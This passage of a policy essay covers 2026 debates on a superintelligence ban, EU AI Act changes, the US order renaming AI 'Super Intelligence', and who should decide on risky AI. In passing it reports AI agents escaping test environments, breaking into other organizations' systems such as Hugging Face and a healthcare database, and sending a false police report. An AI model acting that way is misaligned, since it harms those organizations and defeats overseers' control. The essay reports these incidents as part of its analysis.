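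The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any AI system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". A system also counts if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level.

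The definition based on human performance is much broader than what most people mean by superintelligence. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, it includes systems that only match human performance, and on many tasks rather than essentially all. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. If it means an average person, today's leading models may well qualify already. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

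Speeches also shift between meanings of "superintelligence" in this way, but in a law the shift could have serious consequences. The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. A company could face the "corporate death penalty" described in the summary for a system that nobody had thought of as superintelligent. Sanders could avoid this by adopting the stricter definition, though the agency would find it harder to test whether a system met that definition before somebody had built one that did.

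Talk of superhuman AI shaped Sanders's bill more than any of the other measures. His prepared remarks cited warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Musk and Alexandr Wang, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course.

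Sanders had other reasons to take on the AI companies. Voters in the November midterms approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, a result he called "an unmistakable message" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also mentioned recent failures in banking, air travel and email that some people suspected were cyberattacks, although the administration denied that they were major coordinated ones. But anger about data centres doesn't explain a ban on superintelligence, since it would lead more naturally to a ban on data centres, which Sanders had already proposed.

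His record also bears on whether fear of extinction draws politicians away from present harms. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and in June 2026 he proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a public stake in AI companies. He didn't drop these concerns when he took up human survival, and the December speech also covered jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. One senator's speeches can't settle the question, since he could still spend his limited committee time on the ban.

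Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterms, will control which bills get a vote. But most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The bill, which is based on the most literal reading of the warnings, is one of the least likely to become law.

### What Europe banned and what it postponed

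The European Union offers a better test of whether talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from present harms, because its lawmakers have changed binding rules. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. It banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake naked pictures of real people, and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These are clear present harms, and the measure went from proposal to enforceable ban within a year in which warnings about superintelligence were constantly in the news. This suggests that the warnings still left lawmakers time to deal with other issues.

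The ban's supporters wanted to protect people, especially women and children, from sexual images made without their consent. They could point to a scandal from around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized pictures of real women and of children. That scandal easily explains the ban, and superintelligence had no evident part in it.

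The postponement fits the critics' worries much better. The high-risk duties are the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with present harms, because they cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. They include data quality checks and human oversight. Companies were due to start complying with most of them in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, with the later date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

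When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were late, so companies didn't know exactly what they would have to do, and that some member states hadn't yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. Companies had lobbied for a delay, which explains it at least as well as the missing standards do, and neither explanation depends on superintelligence.

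Talk of superhuman AI might still have influenced the delay indirectly, through promises rather than warnings. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she now expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year instead of around 2050. An official who believes such a machine is nearly here, and that America and China will own it, may be more willing to relax rules that seem to hold Europe back. This is a reasonable guess about the effect of describing AI as a race, but the Commission's published reasons for the delay are standards and costs.

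Critics could also point out that the EU kept the Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models on schedule while delaying protection against biased hiring software by more than a year. Those rules require developers to assess "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among them. We would expect this pattern if catastrophic risks had displaced present harms. But the code of practice had been ready since July 2025, and the standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. If the Commission keeps to its new dates once the standards are finished, that will support its explanation for the delay. If it proposes another delay, lobbying will look like a much better explanation.

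## The US order to rename AI "Super Intelligence"

In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. He left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name covers everything the old one did, from systems that prove theorems to programs that sort email. The government did not adopt the rules that people who warn about superintelligence want.

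### From a complaint to an announcement

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of his AI Action Plan that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and called the technology "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On September 19, 2026, he opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, with options that included "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence.

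Three days later he announced a different choice to the United Nations General Assembly. All US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now use "Super Intelligence", which he called a "much more accurate term". He left open whether the name would catch on, saying, "Let's see if I have any power."

In the same speech, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings from AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change, which he dismisses too. He used those advocates' term for what they fear most to describe something he wants the United States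 to win in a race with China.

A State Department official then told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" in all their documents and positions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the new name at the UN the next day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed their ban the same day. They wanted to make it a crime to build "superintelligence", almost the same word the president had chosen about a day earlier as the name for all AI.

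### What the order covers

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29. The order applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material from the executive branch. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and technical documents keep their wording unless someone changes them separately, and that the order doesn't bind Congress, the states or private companies.

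The order also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, this might let an official ignore a letter from a citizen who wrote "AI". So far the effect seems to have been milder. On November 13, while a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, and then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thinks Mullin may have been joking about the name.

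The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. The system must also take in information about its surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to work out options.

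An ordinary spam filter seems to meet this definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It learns from messages users have marked as junk, predicts whether a new message is junk, and filters it out if so. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of addresses probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't build a model. The definition doesn't require the system to be better than a person at anything.

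This definition may be temporary. The order required Kratsios to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had 60 days, which ended on November 28. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, since he could have given the president a draft without publishing it. Eight days after the deadline, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still used the old definition to explain the term.

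Trump also called on Congress to write the new name into law. Wiley Rein points out that until Congress does so, the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

### The accord with the companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The accord says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

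1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
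4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The clause about models breaking into other systems addressed a real problem. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission.

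The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that broke its promise of an outside audit would not be breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the year's safety failures. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views, since it allows that the government might eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations.

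Despite its title, the accord doesn't apply to everything the government now calls Super Intelligence. That name also covers systems such as spam filters, which don't need oversight by a board committee, so the accord has to use another term, "frontier models", for the systems it applies to.

### Who uses the name

Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on October 8 that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", but Axios found that the White House was still using the term. Even the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has appeared on a web page whose menu includes "Lead the World in AI".

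By December, Giella found that officials had mostly complied, though several agencies mixed the two names. On a web page about Pax Silica, an agreement on the supply chain for AI, the State Department calls the agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One was AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, an acronym that would no longer fit if "AI" were replaced.

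Other agencies are still adopting the name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has said it is updating its communications. New bodies can use the name from the start, as the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force does. That may make the name harder for a later president to remove, because doing so would mean renaming organizations as well as editing web pages.

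The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued one requiring state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company that sells the same software to both governments may therefore have to call it SI in one set of documents and AI in the other. This is mostly a nuisance, but Wiley Rein warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also expects the change to cause problems for people who run compliance programmes.

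Congress may also resist. On December 1 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general from the following year. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they had met or nearly met what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't promise this for every member, but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

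### A law against superintelligence, read by an agency that has thousands of them

Trump has also renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Even people who dislike that name can tell which body of water it refers to, because nothing else was called that. But "superintelligence" already had a meaning, and most of what the government now calls Super Intelligence doesn't fit that meaning.

The table compares the order's definition with two narrower ones, Bostrom's and the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill's definition includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

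| System | Federal "Super Intelligence" | Sanders and Casar's bill | Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from examples | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that beats every grandmaster | Yes | No | No |
| Today's leading AI models | Yes | Arguably | No |
| System far better than the best people at practically everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2029 barring companies from operating a superintelligence without the Commerce Department's approval, and the law's sponsors use the word in Bostrom's sense. By then the department's staff would have spent more than two years using "Super Intelligence" for every AI system the department owns, including its email filter.

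If the law defines "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, it would not cover a spam filter. Agencies have to follow a definition in a statute, and Trump's order applies only as far as the law permits. The department would still need a new term for its own guidance, because a form headed "Super Intelligence approvals" would seem to cover spam filters too. The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill begins "An artificial intelligence system", so officials who enforced the bill would have to use the term that the order tells them not to acknowledge.

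The case is harder if the sponsors leave the word undefined. American courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning at the time Congress passed the law. A company accused of running a superintelligence without approval could cite thousands of federal web pages that use the name for ordinary software, and argue that the word had become too vague to justify a punishment. Officials who disliked the law might also undermine it by demanding applications for every spam filter in the country, which would make the law look ridiculous and leave its staff little time to examine any dangerous system.

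A judge would probably reject the idea that Congress meant to license spam filters. The sponsors' speeches and decades of writing about superintelligence would count against it, and since 2024 courts haven't had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But the case could take years, and the company might finish its machine in the meantime.

The confusion would be worse if Congress had first done what Trump asked and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law. The law would then use "super intelligence" to mean all AI and "superintelligence", without the space, to mean a machine that surpasses everyone.

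Legislators can avoid nearly all of this by writing a definition, and the order gives them a good reason to write a careful one. Kratsios's task is more awkward, because keeping the broad definition means the name still covers spam filters, while limiting it to the most advanced systems leaves agencies with no approved name for the rest.

### The case for the name and the case against it

The administration mainly argues that the new name is more accurate. According to the order, today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and the leading systems do much more than imitate parts of human thought. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 support this claim about the leading systems, but they don't support renaming other AI systems. The order's reasons refer to "frontier systems", while its definition covers all AI. Even for the best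 systems, the order claims only that they "increasingly represent" a new era.

Trump himself objects to the word "artificial". "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on December 4, adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He may mean that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and some people may hear it that way. But the word can also just mean that people made something, which is as true of today's systems as of the programs of 1955.

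A more persuasive defence is that the old name wasn't neutral either. John McCarthy chose it partly to set his project apart from a rival field, and a government that wants to promote a technology may reasonably give it a cheerful name. The order openly states this aim, saying that federal terminology should reflect "limitless opportunities". Guy Zidkia, head of the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term "acknowledges the direction" in which the industry is already moving. But he also defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, so by his own definition the name describes what AI may become rather than today's products.

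Hendrix connects the change to Trump's wish to appear dominant. He points out that the administration's stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and that Trump said of Super Intelligence, "you're probably not going to have a second place". That wish may well explain why the name appeals to Trump, but it would be a poor reason to reject the name if the name were accurate.

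The companies have more to gain than the government does. Under the government's definition, a firm that sells a spam filter to a federal agency can now accurately call it Super Intelligence. Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI division SpaceXSI, Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with investors, and Huang defended it in an interview. This is a strong example for critics who think talk of superintelligence works as advertising.

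Lieu's position suggests a more serious objection, which is that people need a separate word for a machine that surpasses everyone. If a scientist tells a Senate committee that superintelligence might escape human control, a senator could cite the executive order and reply that the government has been using superintelligence for years without any trouble. This would be the same kind of mistake as treating a chess program as evidence about a machine that could run a country.

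### What the name has done to public opinion

There is little direct evidence of what most Americans think of the new name. People on the social network Bluesky mocked Mullin for correcting a reporter while every flight in the country was grounded, and the technology writer Charlie Warzel posted, "Release me from this hell." A few irritated posts are weak evidence of wider opinion. The polls of September 2026 do not help much either, because Trump announced the name near the end of that month and signed the order a week later.

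Hou and colleagues' experiment with human-like wording gives some reason to expect the new name to have a small effect. But a name that ranks a machine above people may affect them differently from a verb such as "think", and Americans could see "Super Intelligence" on government websites for years. Some will encounter the name as children, because the White House has launched a competition for children to explore the technology under that name.

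The name could make some people more worried about AI and others less. Someone who reads that an agency uses Super Intelligence to process her tax return might be alarmed that such a machine has her records, or might trust the result too much. Someone else might learn that the term usually means a chatbot and stop listening when scientists warn about superintelligence. If these reactions offset each other, a poll could find no change in average concern even though the name had changed many people's minds. Pollsters who test the name's effect should therefore also ask people what they think "super intelligence" means.

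## Who gets to decide when human survival is said to be at stake

If superintelligence might kill everyone, someone has to decide whether anybody may build it. So far AI companies have mostly decided for themselves. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence makes this look natural by suggesting that the machine is coming anyway, so there is nothing to vote on; that only engineers can understand it, so voters aren't qualified to judge it; and that extinction is close, so there is no time to ask them.

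But many people who warn about the danger want the public to have more say, and the 2025 statement would keep superintelligence prohibited until it had strong public support. People who share a belief about the danger can reach opposite conclusions about who should decide.

### Is there anything left to vote on?

O'Sullivan complains that executives describe AGI as if it were a natural force. When they say nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He also points out that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks such a date is near enough to attract investment but far enough off to postpone questions about accountability. This point fits 2026 less well, because many company heads now talk about human-level AI arriving in the next few years.

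People who call superintelligence "inevitable" may mean that somebody will eventually work out how to build it, or that nobody can influence who builds it, when, or under what rules. The first claim could easily be true even if the second is false. By 1903 somebody was probably going to build a working aeroplane soon, but governments still decided who could fly one and how safe it had to be.

The best argument that superhuman AI is inevitable is that a company or country that stops alone will fall behind. That gives a single company good reason to doubt that it can change much by itself. But voters still have something to decide, because a government can restrain all the companies in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments about theirs.

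In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025) studied public statements by influential technology commentators and concluded that the commentators' assumptions about time "reduce the space for democratic intervention". The study covers only what commentators say, and listeners may not believe them. O'Sullivan goes further and claims that the result is "learned helplessness", a feeling among citizens that they can't shape technology and must leave it to engineers. He gives no measurements to support this.

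An experiment could test O'Sullivan's claim. Researchers could give two groups the same article about superintelligence with different last paragraphs. In one version, superintelligence arrives whatever governments do, and in the other, its arrival depends on what they allow. The researchers would then measure readers' *political efficacy* (their sense that they can influence political decisions) and invite everyone to write to their representative. If readers of the first version felt less able to influence AI and wrote fewer letters, that would be good evidence for the claim.

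The indirect evidence is mixed. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs to AI rarely thought of it as a political problem, which looks a little like helplessness. But American voters approved nearly every measure to restrict data centres in November 2026, so they plainly thought they could stop something. However, it is much easier to imagine stopping a local data centre than a superintelligence.

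### Who is qualified to judge?

Experts have a strong claim to authority on technical questions. Most voters can't tell whether a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive the people testing it. But technical expertise can't settle whether to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe in return for faster cures. O'Sullivan compares that choice to transport policy, which people can debate without understanding how an engine works.

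The comparison is a bit too easy, because voters know what a car crash is and roughly how often crashes happen, while experts on AI disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. A voter who would accept a 1% risk but not a 20% risk has to rely on experts to judge which figure to believe, preferably some who don't work for the AI companies. A jury relies on a pathologist's evidence in much the same way, but still decides the verdict itself.

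In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, challenge the idea that safety is mainly a technical matter. They wrote it while the British government was preparing its Bletchley summit and putting £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. They argue that only a *sociotechnical* approach could limit AI's dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as part of the larger social systems around it.

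Investigators who treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a purely technical problem would ask how to train agents that stay inside their test environment. Those who took a sociotechnical view would also ask why executives hurried the tests after employees had warned them about poor monitoring. Engineers have no special authority on the second question, and a labour inspector or accident investigator might well answer it better.

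Lazar and Nelson also noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. A company that sets its own definition of safety can do both and still call itself safer. According to a Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop Lazar helped organize, much AI safety work leaves out community groups, though it was unclear exactly what role they should have.

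Some people think a broader definition of AI safety only causes confusion. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who sees an obvious difference between preventing extinction and making image generators depict a wider range of people. He is right that these are different problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sensibly proposes judging every effort to prevent harm on its merits, whatever its label. But somebody still has to compare those merits, and skill at building models doesn't qualify anyone to do that for everyone else.

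Attempts to align AI with what people want face the same difficulty. An article in Common Dreams asks, "aligned with whom?" A system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would meet the technical goal of alignment, but the political result would be disastrous.

The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The sample wasn't nationally representative, and the answers may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI. If voters did hand such decisions to AI, Vallor's concern about moral deskilling would apply to them.

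### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how political leaders gain permission to set aside ordinary rules, a process they called *securitisation*. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a nation, and asks for exceptional measures to protect it. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim.

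According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), securitisation succeeds only if the public, legislators or other important groups accept that there is a threat and tolerate the response. Success doesn't show that the threat is real, because leaders can persuade people to fear something harmless. They can also fail to persuade people about something deadly.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations and the press. They distinguished the language of *threat*, which involves an enemy, urgency and exceptional powers, from that of *risk*, which involves causes of harm, monitoring and regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, they counted 696 references to China. About 11% of the passages they labelled in that report concerned military matters and 3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's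 2023 order on AI, 20% concerned regulation and under 2% concerned military matters.

These results suggest that fear of a rival country leads to talk of exceptional measures more readily than fear of AI itself does. But 25 texts is a small sample, and a commission on national security was always likely to discuss soldiers more than an order on safe development was. Even scientists who warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" mostly asked for research and international regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in the more drastic "threat" category, which seems doubtful because its signatories asked for reducing the risk to be a "global priority" and didn't ask for any particular powers.

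Leaders can also use the language of survival to get rid of rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), treating AI leadership as a matter of national security turns choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". A politician who opposes a safety law can then accuse its supporters of helping China instead of explaining what is wrong with the law.

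So far, governments seem to have mostly handled these fears through ordinary administration. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appeared near each other in European, American and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. The European texts centred on "high risk" systems and the checks these must pass before sale. In the American texts, "safety" was closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability".

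This counts somewhat against the idea that talk of existential danger leads straight to emergency rule. However, Guo and Zhang chose documents such as the EU's AI Act, which came out of ordinary lawmaking, so they were unlikely to find many emergency powers. Governments can also oppress people through routine administration, without declaring an emergency. *Securitising AI* describes how Gulf states combine modernization with "regime resilience", partly through surveillance systems.

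### The emergency argument

The case for bypassing ordinary politics needs four premises:

1. AI may soon threaten everyone's survival.
2. Legislatures and courts can't respond in time.
3. Exceptional powers would reduce the danger more than ordinary laws could.
4. The people who held those powers would use them for this purpose and then give them up.

If the first premise is true, the record gives some support to the second. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes governments for being slow to regulate catastrophic risks and for dealing piecemeal with privacy, consumer safety and other separate problems. More than three years after the extinction statement, Congress still hadn't passed a law on the most powerful systems. It had plenty of time, since European lawmakers took their ban on nudification apps from proposal to enforcement in about a year. Congress didn't pass a law because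 its members didn't agree, and an emergency doesn't give a president the right to ignore legislators' disagreement with him.

The premise is much stronger for dangers that develop within days. The agents in OpenAI's test went from exchanging messages to attacking Hugging Face in less than a week, and no parliament could have debated a response in that time. But legislators can authorize emergency action in advance, as the law already does for firefighters who need to enter a burning house. The SAFE AI Act would similarly give the Commerce Secretary power to order emergency halts. A fast-moving danger is therefore a good reason to pass such a law beforehand, with limits on how long a halt can last and a court to review it.

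Whether the third premise holds depends on the measure proposed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that many proposals for AI need no exceptional powers. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and testing, and makers of drugs and aircraft already face similar requirements. Governments would probably find it harder to introduce a system for registering and monitoring every AI model above a certain ability without convincing people that their survival depended on it. As an extreme case, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Bostrom's discussion of mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilization.

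Urgent warnings don't have to come with drastic demands. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a letter of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked the government for more investment and cooperation, which any legislature could provide through an ordinary budget. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* that the companies were meanwhile fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

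The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Wæver warned in 1993 that states might use securitisation to expand their power without good reason. Officials with emergency powers over AI might also decide that survival required them to build superintelligence first, as the proposal for a new Manhattan Project implied. Newport makes a similar point about companies, arguing that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to "care less about the damage" they do.

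Nuclear weapons endangered everyone, yet the countries that had them kept them for their own security. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) calls long-term reliance on them "a recipe for catastrophe". But countries gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and then negotiated a treaty. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, national self-interest can therefore help everyone when countries fear the same danger more than they fear each other.

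In the United States, politicians have so far talked about an AI emergency much more than they have used emergency powers. Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency but asked Congress to respond through ordinary legislation. President Trump could declare an emergency, but he has largely left AI companies to police themselves. If American voters have lost control over AI, it is mostly because their government hasn't used the powers it already had.

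### The same danger as an argument for consent

Émile Torres, who wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* with Timnit Gebru, also starts from the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026), Torres concludes that companies have no right to build it without permission and calls what they are doing "a form of tyranny".

Torres imagines the head of a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would presumably rush to stop him. The heads of AI companies carry on working while saying their products might kill people on every continent.

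The argument relies on the executives' own estimates, so it has some force even for people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. If the executives believe what they say, they are risking other people's lives without asking, and if they don't, they are frightening the public with a danger they have made up. Unlike the earlier argument that people need to be told about the risk, this one would still apply if the companies told the public everything they knew, because warning people about a risk is not the same as getting their consent to it.

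Altman seemed to accept this principle in 2016, when he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. Otherwise, he said, people could fairly ask why its founders got to decide what happened to them. OpenAI never did this, and its board now consists mostly of current and former business executives. Torres says Altman was lying. Altman may have changed his mind, but he has never explained who should decide instead.

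Torres is less careful with some of the evidence. The essay says Amodei put the chance that AI "might kill everyone" at 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Torres also predicts that voters would probably shut down the whole enterprise, and cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. Disliking AI at work is very different from wanting to abolish it, and when pollsters offered both options, more Americans chose to slow AI development than to stop it.

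The principle behind the argument also needs qualifying. If nobody could impose a risk of death on others without their consent, nobody could drive a car. Most people accept the danger from cars because it is small, because they benefit from driving, and because elected governments set the rules. If consent meant that everyone had to agree, any one of about eight billion people could veto superintelligence, or anything else. Consent therefore has to mean some kind of collective decision.

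It is hard to say who should take part in that decision. The US Congress can regulate most of the leading companies, but it represents only about 4% of the world's people. Torres wants everyone affected to have a say, but no existing institution could hold a vote that broad. A treaty approved by many national governments is probably the closest available substitute, although some of those governments don't consult their own citizens.

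Supporters of faster development can also appeal to consent, because a patient who might be saved by a drug that AI discovers hasn't agreed to a delay. Unlike extinction, a pause can be reversed, which favours pausing until the public decides, but the loss is permanent for patients who die during the pause.

The emergency argument and the consent argument don't always conflict. An official could order a brief halt to give legislators time to decide. The consent argument would count against that official only if the halt kept being extended or the legislators never decided.

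### Asking a judge to stop the companies

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Two of the defendants now have "Super Intelligence" in their names, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developing AGI or superintelligence is one of five practices the plaintiffs list as unlawful.

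The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger, presumably to show the court that the companies have harmed them directly.

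Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the executives' warnings against them. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that, in the meantime, "there will be great companies created". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. The plaintiffs comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of products that could "kill us all" as inevitable.

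An executive's guess about the future is weak evidence that a company is breaking the law today. The plaintiffs' allegations about specific incidents may be more useful in court. They say AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could hold companies responsible for such incidents without forming a view about extinction, but might then order better security instead of a halt to the whole field. The day after the plaintiffs filed suit, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

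Going to court is an ordinary democratic procedure, since elected legislators wrote the law that the plaintiffs want the judge to apply. But if the plaintiffs won, one judge in one state would have decided the future of a technology that affects the whole world, which isn't consent in Torres's sense. Supporters of the suit could answer that the companies would then have to ask legislators for permission, instead of everyone else having to seek a ban.

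The suit might also change how companies talk. If judges treat public warnings as admissions, lawyers will tell executives to stop giving them, and the public will hear less from the people who know most about the newest models. But a warning that could make a company lose a lawsuit is harder to dismiss as advertising.

### What happens when citizens deliberate

O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over contentious uses of AI, such as facial recognition in a town. In a citizens' assembly, people usually chosen partly by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. A *deliberative poll* is similar, but its organizers ask participants the same questions before and after the discussion. Comparing their answers with those of a control group that took no part shows how much the deliberation changed their minds.

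Several groups have organized deliberations about AI:

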